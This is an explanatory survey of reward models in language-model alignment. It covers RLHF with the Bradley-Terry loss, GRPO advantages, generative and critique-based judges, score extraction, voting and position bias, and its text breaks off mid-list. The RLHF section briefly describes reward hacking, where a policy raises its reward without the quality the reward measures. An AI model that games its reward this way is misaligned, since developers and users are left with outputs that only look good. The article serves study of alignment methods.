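# Generative and critique-based reward models: training, use in alignment, and cost-effectiveness

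## What a reward model does in alignment training

A reward model is a program, almost always a modified language model, that scores another language model's answers. Developers use these scores late in training, after the model has learned to predict text, to make good answers more likely. Predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described models trained only to predict text as not aligned with their users. Alignment training tries to close that gap, using the reward model's scores as the measure of a good answer.

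The classical reward model returns a single number. More recent designs modify this method by first writing a critique or a chain of reasoning, then deriving the reward from that text. These generative reward models, or judges for short, take more compute to run.

### Where no rule can check the answer

A rule-based program can grade some answers. It can compare the last line of a mathematics solution with the known result, or run code against its tests, and award one point or none. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that these checks need problems with an accessible right answer. Many checks also grade only the final outcome, which gives little guidance on the steps in between.

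Most requests to an assistant have no correct answer to check a response against, so somebody has to judge the response. Among the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected at OpenAI, about 57% were open-ended generation and brainstorming, and about 18% were classification and question answering. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Nobody can write a test that finds the better poem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that outside a few well-specified domains, the criteria are varied and there is often no reference answer.

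People cannot score every answer during training, though. The mathematics model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 sampled answers to each, or more than nine million answers in a single pass. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a model to them, and use that model to score the answers.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in order

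The procedure (RLHF for short) starts with a model that already follows instructions to some extent. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs by training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, on answers that hired labellers wrote to about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the model answers each prompt several times and a labeller ranks the answers. The OpenAI team employed about 40 contractors, used some 33,000 prompts for this step and showed between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each containing two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so when the team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. The team therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together.

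Human labels of this kind are noisy. Two of the project's labellers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 70% of the time. The reward models therefore agreed with a labeller about as often as another labeller would, so a good reward model can have an accuracy in the low seventies on human comparisons.

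The next step fits the reward model to the pairs. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

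Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4. The formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69 that a labeller prefers A. The training loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller chose B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the response the labeller rejected, so it is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 0.69 if the labeller chose B.

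Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores until the labellers' own written answers averaged zero. The formula also assumes that answers can be ranked in a single order. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative, centred on avoiding this assumption, in which a language model chooses between two answers directly.

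Finally, the policy, as the literature calls the language model being trained, answers new prompts. The reward model scores each sampled answer, or rollout, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Without some such restraint, the policy drifts toward texts that the preference data doesn't cover. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes how this growing distance from the training examples forces the reward model to extrapolate. When it extrapolates badly, the policy can gain reward without the quality that the reward is meant to measure, a failure known as reward hacking.

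The method worked well enough to become standard. Labellers preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one of several stages in training an assistant, and Lambert places it between training on example answers and training on verifiable rewards.

### GRPO and best-of-N

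The OpenAI team's reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, runs an extra model, typically about the size of the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in an answer. *DeepSeekMath* introduced an algorithm without it. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. Each rollout then gets an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training pushes towards or away from it:

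advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four sampled answers receive rewards of 7, 5, 5 and 3, their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 1.41, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the answer with reward 7 more likely and the answer with reward 3 less likely, while the two with reward 5 don't push the model in either direction. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, even if it belongs to a bad sentence in a good answer.

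Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the division, which would give 2, 0, 0 and −2. The choice matters when the rewards are close together. Rewards of 5.1, 5, 5 and 4.9 also produce advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the original formula amplifies a gap that may be just noise in the reward model. If all four rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A reward model that scores in whole points will produce such ties more often than one that outputs a continuous score.

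Recent systems for training reasoning models often use GRPO, largely because dropping the extra model saves memory, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026).

A reward model is also useful without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score, which in the example above is the answer with reward 7. Each request requires generating and scoring N answers. If developers instead train the policy on the highest-scoring answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling.

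### How a language model becomes a scalar reward model

A language model computes a long list of internal numbers at each token of a text, and its final layer converts the numbers at the last token into probabilities for the next one. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with a small one that has a single output. The model takes the prompt and answer together, and the new layer computes the score from the internal numbers at the last token. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss then adjusts the whole network. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, partly to save compute and partly because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

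Scoring this way is fast because the network processes all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, in one pass. Generating text is slower because each new token depends on those before it, so a 300-token critique takes 300 sequential steps. Besta and colleagues accordingly treat scoring with a scalar reward model as a light part of the training loop, considerably lighter than generating text with the policy.

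A scalar reward model has to evaluate an answer in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can't check a long calculation by redoing it step by step. It also gives the same text the same score every time, which is why Liu, Wang and colleagues find that repeated sampling rarely helps. A model that writes its judgement can write a different one each time, and voting over several may give a better result than any single judgement.

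### The prompted judge

The simplest generative reward model is an ordinary language model given instructions for judging, a user's question and two answers. It needs no further training. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. Under this prompt, the model must briefly compare the answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, avoid favouring an answer for its length or position, and give its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie.

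Such a judge can replace human labellers, providing the preferences from which a scalar reward model learns, or it can score rollouts directly while the policy trains. Both methods are called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They are attractive because human annotation is expensive and, as Wu (2025) observes in *Sailing by the Stars*, may not scale easily across domains or tasks.

Mahan and colleagues found that reasoning before giving a verdict made a language model a much better judge on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, but that training helped more. They compared several reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Without training as a judge, the model matched the labels 52% of the time when it gave only a verdict, which is close to chance, and 68% when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over 32 attempts. A scalar model trained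 on the dataset's pairs reached about 73 to 74%. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark, reasoning raised the untrained judge's accuracy from 61% to 75%.

These figures need careful interpretation because the base model is small and stronger models judge better. Mahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which untrained judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. UltraFeedback's labels also come from a language model that rated other models' answers, so the trained reward models had learned that model's preferences and the untrained judge had not.

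In one example from the same paper, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names a dolphin and a shark, and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge writes that the longer list is more comprehensive. A trained judge writes that the user asked for two and chooses the shorter answer. A scalar model would have returned only two numbers, so a developer who disagreed with them would have had no stated reason to examine.

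### Families of reward models

Liu, Wang and colleagues sort reward models by what they output. A scalar model, such as the one OpenAI used in 2022, outputs only a number. A critique-plus-scalar model, of which CLoud is the usual example, writes an assessment with one output layer and produces a score with another. A purely textual model writes its verdict in words or digits, and software extracts the reward from the text. DeepSeek-GRM, the judge that Liu, Wang and colleagues trained, is of this type. The boundaries between these types are a matter of convention, and Liu, Xu and colleagues count the critique-plus-scalar design as a special type of generative model.

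Reward models also differ in what they score. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two, as in the MT-Bench prompt. DeepSeek-GRM is pointwise and by default gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, although it can read several answers together before scoring each one. Pointwise scores fit GRPO directly because the algorithm needs one number per rollout. With a pairwise judge, those numbers have to be derived from comparisons, and comparing every pair takes 6 comparisons for 4 rollouts and 2,016 for 64.

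Most reward models assess a finished answer. Process reward models instead score each step of a solution, which gives denser feedback but requires costly labels for each step.

### Two claims for written judgement

The case for generative reward models rests on two separate claims. The first is that, given the same number of human labels, a model that generates text before scoring a response will judge better than a scalar model. The second is that a laboratory with a fixed computing budget will get a better policy by spending part of it on critiques than by spending that part on a larger scalar model, more rollouts or longer training.

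Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks, but Liu, Xu and colleagues find that, with the same base model, generative ones typically do better in some reasoning tasks, especially at picking the best of several candidates. Both can be true, because ranking whatever models exist is a different test from comparing models that share a base model.

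The claim about computing is harder to establish. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that drawing more judgements from a model with 27 billion parameters can beat moving to a much larger judge, but they measured this on reward-model benchmarks. Liu, Xu and colleagues caution that accuracy on such benchmarks may not match a reward model's usefulness in best-of-N or reinforcement learning. A judge that scores higher on a benchmark could still yield no better policy for the money, and the only way to find out is to train the policies and compare them.

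## How a written judgement becomes a number

GRPO needs one number for every rollout, but a judge produces text. Developers can convert the text into a number in several ways, and the choice matters because the conversion can lose information from the critique. For example, if a critique explains why one answer is slightly better but both receive a 7, the policy learns nothing from the difference.

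### The probability of an answer token

A developer can use the probabilities that a judge assigns to its next token as rewards. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes the simplest version. The judge reads a problem x and a solution y, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the reward is the probability of "Yes":

r(x, y) = P("Yes" | x, y, question)

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for one solution and 0.6 for another, it would write "Yes" both times, but the first solution still gets a higher reward.

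A pairwise judge offers the probability of "A" instead, which depends on what answer A is up against. The usual opponent is a reference answer. Mahan and colleagues turn the resulting probability p into a reward by running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards:

r(answer) − r(reference) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.69 gives 0.8, which is the gap between the scores of 1.2 and 0.4 in the earlier example.

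This works badly when the judge reasons first. Once a critique has concluded that A is better, the token "A" is almost certain to follow, however close the decision was. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined a judge that reasoned about one answer at a time, and found that about 42% of its probabilities were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9. The log formula makes this worse by turning 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9, a large gap in reward for a difference that probably means nothing. Leaving out the reasoning avoids the problem but loses the benefit of a written critique.

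### Written scores and expected scores

A judge can also write its score in the text, as DeepSeek-GRM does. This works with any language model, including one whose probabilities the developer can't see, but whole-number scores are coarse.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how coarse these scores are by counting ties. They had untrained judges score pairs of answers from RewardBench on a scale of 1 to 9, without reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did so in 35%. A scale of 1 to 99 didn't eliminate ties, which occurred in 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

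Many of these ties hide a preference. Suppose the judge's probabilities for one answer are 0.2 on a score of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. For another answer they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The most likely score is 7 for both. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that taking the most likely score maps different distributions to the same grade. The expected score keeps them apart by weighting each possible score by its probability:

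expected score = 6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1

The second answer gets 6.9. In the pairs that the two judges had tied on the nine-point scale, the expected score picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Wang, Zhang and Choi found the expected score more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases across all their judges, prompt formats and test sets.

The range of the scale also matters, but its effect is unpredictable. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range was best in at least one. A developer therefore has to test different ranges on labelled data to find the best one for a particular judge. Expected scores again beat the single most likely score in most runs.

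Reasoning narrows the distribution of scores, as it does the probability of "A". When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation before scoring RewardBench answers, the average standard deviation of its score distribution fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Using expected scores, Llama was right 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

Mahan and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning greatly improved the same Llama model as a judge when it chose between two answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that reasoning helped Llama in that format, raising its accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2%. When the model instead scored each of the two answers in a single prompt, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 72.1%. All these judges were untrained. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained a judge with 8 billion parameters to score single answers, and removing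 the critique lowered its average accuracy on two benchmarks from 74.0% to 71.6%. So reasoning seems to harm mainly untrained judges that give scores, whether they read one answer or two at a time.

### A scalar layer that reads the critique

In the critique-plus-scalar design, after the model writes its critique, the output layer computes a score from the model's hidden state at the end of the combined prompt, answer and critique. Exact ties are rare because the score is continuous, so one answer might score 1.37 and another 1.29.

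The drawback is that the score is tied less closely to the critique, because the output layer can rely instead on what the network computed from the answer itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they rebuilt CLoud on a model with 27 billion parameters. The scores hardly changed even though the critiques varied a lot from one sample to the next.

When the judge writes the score itself, the score can closely match the critique. Song and colleagues took 2,000 critiques from their judge, removed the scores and asked GPT-5 to infer them from the text. The inferred and original scores had a correlation of 0.89. A person reading the critique would therefore get a good idea of the reward, although this doesn't prove that the critique caused the score.

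### Voting

An expected score computed after a critique depends on that critique, and another sample might have described a different fault. Voting draws several critiques and combines their verdicts, so the result reflects some of the uncertainty that a score based on one critique leaves out.

When a scalar layer produces the score, voting means averaging the scores from several critiques. If three critiques lead to scores of 1.31, 1.29 and 1.30, their average of 1.30 is hardly better than any one of them, because averaging works by cancelling random differences between samples and these scores barely differ. Averaging eight scores raised the rebuilt CLoud's overall benchmark score from 68.5 to 68.8.

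The usual way to combine pairwise verdicts is by majority vote. If five of eight samples pick A, A wins, just as it would if all eight did, so the size of the preference is lost. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that a judge that cannot declare a tie must pick a winner even when two answers are equally good. A developer can keep the margin by treating the share of votes as a probability, which the formula of Mahan and colleagues allows. Five votes out of eight then give a reward of ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51. A unanimous vote would give an infinite reward, so the reward needs a cap.

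Written scores can simply be added up. If S(i, j) is the score that judgement j gives to answer i, the total over k judgements is

S*(i) = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k)

Suppose four judgements give answer A scores of 7, 7, 8 and 7, and give answer B four 7s. Three of the four judgements would each have produced a tie on their own, but the totals are 29 and 28. A single score from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, while the sum of eight such scores has 73, from 8 to 80. Averaging the scores instead of summing them would give the same ranking. The finer grades come from differences between judgements, so summing adds little when a scalar layer returns nearly the same number each time.

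Results from Song and colleagues' largest judge, which has 32 billion parameters, fit this explanation. It produced ties in 8.2% of benchmark comparisons when it used one judgement, 2.3% with two and 0.47% with eight. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 79.6% and then 81.4%.

Voting can't correct a mistake that most samples share. If a judge rewards length in every critique, a vote over 32 critiques will too. Combining different models might help, and Liu, James and colleagues tested this with six small judges. They pooled the judges' full score distributions and trained a small network to set each judge's weight on each example. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.38, compared with 0.30 for equal weights and 0.34 for the best single judge in each test. The advantage over the best single judge was too uncertain to count on in the first ten tests, although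 it held up better when they added six more. Training the network also requires human scores.

### Discarding poor judgements before the vote

Some critiques are bad because, for example, the judge misread the question or invented a criterion that doesn't apply. A plain vote counts these judgements as much as careful ones.

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to filter out poor judgements. This "meta reward model" is a scalar model that rates judgements rather than answers. It is trained on judgements of sets of answers where the best answer is already known. A judgement counts as correct if it gives that answer the highest score, and the model learns to predict whether a judgement is correct. During voting, it rates all k judgements, and only the scores from the top-rated half are summed.

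In this invented example, the third judgement has misread the question:

| Judgement | Answer A | Answer B | Meta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.4 |

All four judgements together favour B by 29 to 26, but the two with the highest meta scores favour A by 15 to 12. In the actual experiment, filtering 32 judgements this way raised DeepSeek-GRM's overall benchmark score from 71.0 to 72.8. The filter needs one scoring pass per judgement, which takes little compute compared with writing the critique. However, the filter is still a scalar model trained on preference data, so it can have systematic blind spots of its own.

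### Position bias

Judges that see two answers together often show position bias, meaning they favour one position, such as the first, whatever the answers contain. The thorough remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 0.8 chance of being better when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, so the answer wins narrowly, whereas counting only the verdicts would give one win and one loss, a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi average their judges' outputs over both orders.

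Judging both orders doubles the computation, so many systems use a random order instead, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues do for each comparison. Position bias still affects individual verdicts, but it no longer favours any particular rollout on average. Liu, Wang and colleagues shuffle the answers before each sample, so voting averages out some of the bias without extra computation. A pointwise judge reads one answer at a time, so it has no position bias.

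### Rewards from pairwise verdicts

A pointwise judge needs 8 calls to score a group of 8 rollouts. Comparing every pair takes 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Voting multiplies these counts by the number of votes, so 8 votes on each of 28 pairs requires 224 critiques for a single prompt.

The simplest reward for a response is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins. If A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, their rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

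Like human preferences, though, a judge's verdicts can form a cycle. Wang, Zhu and colleagues remove such cycles with an approximate version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose rollout A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The procedure accepts the most lopsided results first, so it places A above B, then B above C, and rejects C's win over A because it would complete the cycle. Each rollout's reward then depends on how many others rank below it. Without this step, the trained policy's win rate on a chat benchmark was 0.6 points lower with a small judge and 1.9 points lower with a larger one.

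Any consistent ranking of eight rollouts gives rewards in equal steps from 7 down to 0, whether the best answer is much better than the rest or only slightly better. This casts doubt on the paper's argument that the rewards also reflect how far apart the answers are, since a much better answer beats more rivals.

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have a judge label each preference as slight, clear or strong, then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts that gives stronger preferences more weight. They used this method to train agents that repair software. Tests decide whether a repair works, and the agent's own model compares the failed attempts with each other while seeing the correct solution. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, a model with 14 billion parameters solved 33.2% of issues when trained with rewards from these comparisons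 and 31.0% without them. Random rewards of the same size gave 30.9%, so the rankings seem to have helped, though the gain is modest.

Tournaments reduce the number of comparisons. Wu and colleagues borrow the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar records in each round. For eight answers, they use five rounds of four games, or 20 comparisons. A knockout bracket needs only seven, but it eliminates half the answers without a win, and the second-best answer may meet the best in the first round, so practical schemes use more matches. Song and colleagues estimate that the knockout method in RRM, another pairwise judge, needs roughly n log n comparisons for n answers. When they trained a policy with RRM, they compared each of eight rollouts with four others, for a total of 32 calls.

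Another approach compares every rollout with the same outside answer. This takes only 8 calls, but each comparison gives only a win or a loss, and Song and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much this shortcut reduces performance. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use several fixed answers, which they call anchors. The model from before reinforcement learning writes them in advance, so the standard doesn't shift as the policy improves. A rollout's reward is the number of anchors it beats. If the policy improves so much that every rollout beats every anchor, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

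| Method | Judge calls for 8 rollouts |
|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 8 |
| One outside reference answer | 8 |
| Swiss system (Wu and colleagues) | 20 |
| Every pair, one order | 28 |
| Four rivals per rollout (RRM) | 32 |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 |
| Eight anchors | 64 |

The paper presents anchors as a way to save calls, but with eight rollouts they do so only if there are three anchors or fewer, and the paper's main experiments used eight anchors. Anchors save more calls in larger groups. With 64 rollouts, using eight anchors takes 512 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 2,016.

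### Do rankings make better rewards than probabilities?

To test their ranking-based reward construction (RRC), Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained judges on about 40,000 human preferences with written explanations, then used GRPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the resulting rewards. The table gives results for the larger judge and a policy that reasons before answering. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model judge prefers the policy's answers to GPT-4's. WildBench scores individual answers to real users' requests, and MATH-500 checks solutions to math problems.

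| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Probability of the answer token | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Ranking within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Anchors, 8 votes per comparison | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

The generative judge was hardly better than the scalar model when its reward came from token probabilities, but it did much better when it only had to rank answers. AlpacaEval compares each answer with a reference, much as the anchor method does, which could inflate the anchor method's score. Given the gains on WildBench and MATH-500, this is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

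Rankings also use more judge calls than a single probability, so the paper compares the methods at an equal number of calls, using a smaller judge. Averaged token probabilities reached 30.1 on AlpacaEval, majority voting 32.8, and ranking within the group 36.4. The extra calls therefore don't account for the improvement. The comparison with the scalar model is less even, because that model learned from the preference labels but not the written explanations.

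### Training a pointwise judge from pairs

If a pointwise judge were as accurate as a pairwise one, most of this would be unnecessary. But the data to train an accurate pointwise judge is hard to collect, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a score that means the same thing across thousands of prompts. Song and colleagues avoid this problem with intergroup relative preference modeling (IRPM), which trains a judge from preference pairs alone to score single answers.

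The judge sees one answer at a time and writes four critiques of each answer in a pair, giving a score with each critique. A score for the preferred answer earns +1 if it is higher than the rejected answer's average score, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected answer earns +1 if it is below the preferred answer's average. For example, if the rejected answer's scores are 5, 6, 4 and 5, their average is 5. Scores of 7, 6, 5 and 8 for the preferred answer then earn +1, +1, −1 and +1, and GRPO makes the critique that earned −1 less likely. When the labellers thought one answer was much better, a score must be more than one point above or below the other answer's average, whichever is correct, to earn +1.

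The team also tried a reward closer to the Bradley-Terry formula, one that grows with the gap between the two answers' scores, but training collapsed. The judge could always increase its reward by pushing the scores further apart, even after it had ranked the answers correctly, so the scores drifted to the extremes.

Song and colleagues compared IRPM with other methods using the same 21,000 preference pairs and the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Averaged over two benchmarks, a scalar Bradley-Terry model scored 71.6%, a pairwise judge 77.7% and the IRPM judge 77.1%. The pairwise judge did better on RM-Bench (84.3% against 79.6%), which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to stylistic bias, while IRPM did better on the harder reasoning pairs of JudgeBench (74.6% against 71.1%).

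They then trained policies with the judges' rewards. A model with 7 billion parameters that initially scored 47.9% on parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, reached 54.0% after training with IRPM's rewards. This was better than the result with RRM, and it took 8 judge calls per prompt instead of 32. With four votes per rollout, which required as many judge calls as the pairwise judges, IRPM reached 56.6% and also beat RM-R1, another pairwise judge. RRM and RM-R1 had both trained on several times as much preference data as IRPM. But MMLU-Pro questions have known answers, so a simple program could have graded the responses. The experiment leaves open how well IRPM would train a policy on requests that a program can't grade.

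## Training on written critiques and reasoning traces

IRPM learns from critiques that the judge writes during training. For most generative judges of 2024, developers collected critiques or reasoning first, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the judge to reproduce them. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same negative-logarithm loss that scalar reward models use, but to the probability of each token in the collected text.

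Preference datasets rarely contain critiques, because labellers usually record only which answer they prefer. The critiques have to come from a stronger model, the judge itself, or a model that already knows which answer the labeller preferred, and the choice of source matters a great deal.

### Critiques from a stronger model

In August 2024, Ankner, Paul and colleagues introduced CLoud, the critique-plus-scalar design described earlier, in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. They had Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters write two answers to each prompt. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters picked the better answer and wrote a critique of each one. For the critiques, they prompted it to assess whether the answer was helpful, relevant and concise, without giving numerical scores.

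Training then took three steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on the 405B model's critiques.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every answer, and put these in place of the 405B model's critiques.
3. Add the scalar layer and train the whole network on the new data with a joint loss.

The joint loss is

L = L(preference) + λ × L(critique)

The preference term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that the model conditions each score on its own critique of the answer. The critique term is the fine-tuning loss, which preserves the model's ability to write critiques and discourages overfitting to the scores. The best weight λ was 1.25 for the 8B model and 0.75 for a 70B version.

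On RewardBench, CLoud beat a classical scalar model with the same base and preference labels by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 points at 70B. Ankner and colleagues also used both kinds of model for best-of-16 sampling on ArenaHard, a set of 500 demanding user requests, and measured how often the selected answer beat one from Llama 3.1 70B. CLoud's advantage there was only 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 points at 70B, so much of the RewardBench gain did not carry over to the answers a user would receive.

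The 405B model labelled the pairs, wrote the critiques and judged the ArenaHard answers. The classical model and CLoud were both trained on the labels, but only CLoud was also trained on the critiques. The comparison therefore controls for labels but not for the extra supervision CLoud received on each pair.

### Why the teacher's critiques mislead the scalar layer

The second step improves the reward model even though it replaces the 405B model's critiques with worse ones. When Ankner and colleagues skipped this step and trained the scalar layer on the original critiques, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B, and the best-of-16 win rate fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points. Three of these four losses are larger than CLoud's advantage over the classical model. At 8B, skipping the step gave worse results than using no critiques.

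A scalar layer trained on the 405B teacher's critiques learns how much weight to give them, but in use it sees only the 8B model's critiques. Suppose that when the 405B model reports a calculation error in one of two answers, that answer loses 95% of the time. To fit this, the layer has to score such answers ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9 below their rivals. The 8B model finds errors less reliably, so suppose that the answers it faults lose only 70% of the time. The right gap is then ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. The layer trained on the teacher's critiques still subtracts 2.9, so a single false report of an error can make a good answer lose. Training the layer on the 8B model's own critiques means it can learn the smaller gap.

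One of the paper's examples illustrates this discounting. The question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The correct answer is −2, but one solution makes a sign error and arrives at −1. The 8B CLoud model's critique of that solution misses the error and calls −1 valid, while its critique of the correct solution complains that the quadratic formula needs more explanation. Yet the model scores the correct solution higher, at 0.0027 compared with −0.0149 for the wrong one. The layer probably relied on the solutions more than on the critiques, as Liu, Wang and colleagues suspected when they rebuilt CLoud. The preference is also very weak. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.0176 means a 50.4% chance that the correct solution is better.

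Averaging the scores from up to 16 sampled critiques added at most 0.70 points on RewardBench's reasoning questions for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B model. It did not change the best-of-N win rate.

### Filtering the model's own critiques

Critic-RM, which a team at Meta first released in November 2024, doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, so even a laboratory that already has the strongest model can use it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 70B write ten critiques of each answer in a set of preference pairs, with a score from 1 to 10 in each critique. They used the scores only to filter the training data, keeping the pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher average score.

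Because the filter works on whole pairs, a poor critique can survive in a pair whose averages are right. The same 70B model therefore refines the remaining critiques. In one version it summarizes the ten critiques of an answer, which tends to drop complaints that appear only once. In the other it rates each critique from 1 to 10 and keeps the best two.

Filtering removes the pairs that the base model misjudges, and the model might have learned the most from these. It also removes pairs that the labeller got wrong. When Yu and colleagues trained on all the pairs, accuracy dropped, especially on the harder chat comparisons, so on balance the filter helped.

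In joint training, critique writing improves with repeated passes over varied examples, while a scalar layer tends to overfit after one pass. Critic-RM therefore uses only the critique loss in its first pass. During the second pass, the weight on that loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, and the weight on the preference loss rises from 0 to 0.9. A constant weight and the reverse order both did worse.

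Yu and colleagues also trained a classical model and their own version of CLoud on the same preference pairs and the same 70B base. The classical model scored 86.4% on RewardBench and CLoud 87.6%. Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with ranked critiques. These scores are 3.2 and 4.1 points above the classical model's, which the paper reports as an advantage of 3.7% to 4.7% because it uses relative figures. Most of Critic-RM's improvement came from the safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%. CLoud beat the classical model by only 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 points in the original 70B experiment.

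A test on RewardBench's mathematics questions suggests that critiques make a reward model less dependent on quirks of its data. Most of the correct solutions are human-written, while the incorrect ones come from GPT-4 and format the final answer differently. When the incorrect solutions were given the same format as the correct ones, the classical model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while Critic-RM's fell by less than one percentage point.

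The other test used CrossEval, a set of comparisons unlike the training data, covering areas such as coding and tool use. The classical model averaged 70.1%, below the 71.8% that Llama 3.1 70B scored as a judge without further training, apparently because some of what it learned from preference training did not transfer. Critic-RM reached 74.7% with ranked critiques. All these results come from a single base model, and the method requires that model to be a competent critic from the start.

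### Learning from wrong verdicts too

CLoud and Critic-RM both keep a scalar layer. Mahan and colleagues dropped it in October 2024 and trained the 8B Llama 3.1 to give its verdict in words. They compared four methods on the 61,000 pairs of UltraFeedback:

- **Direct classification.** The judge reads both answers and learns to output the letter of the preferred one, with no reasoning.
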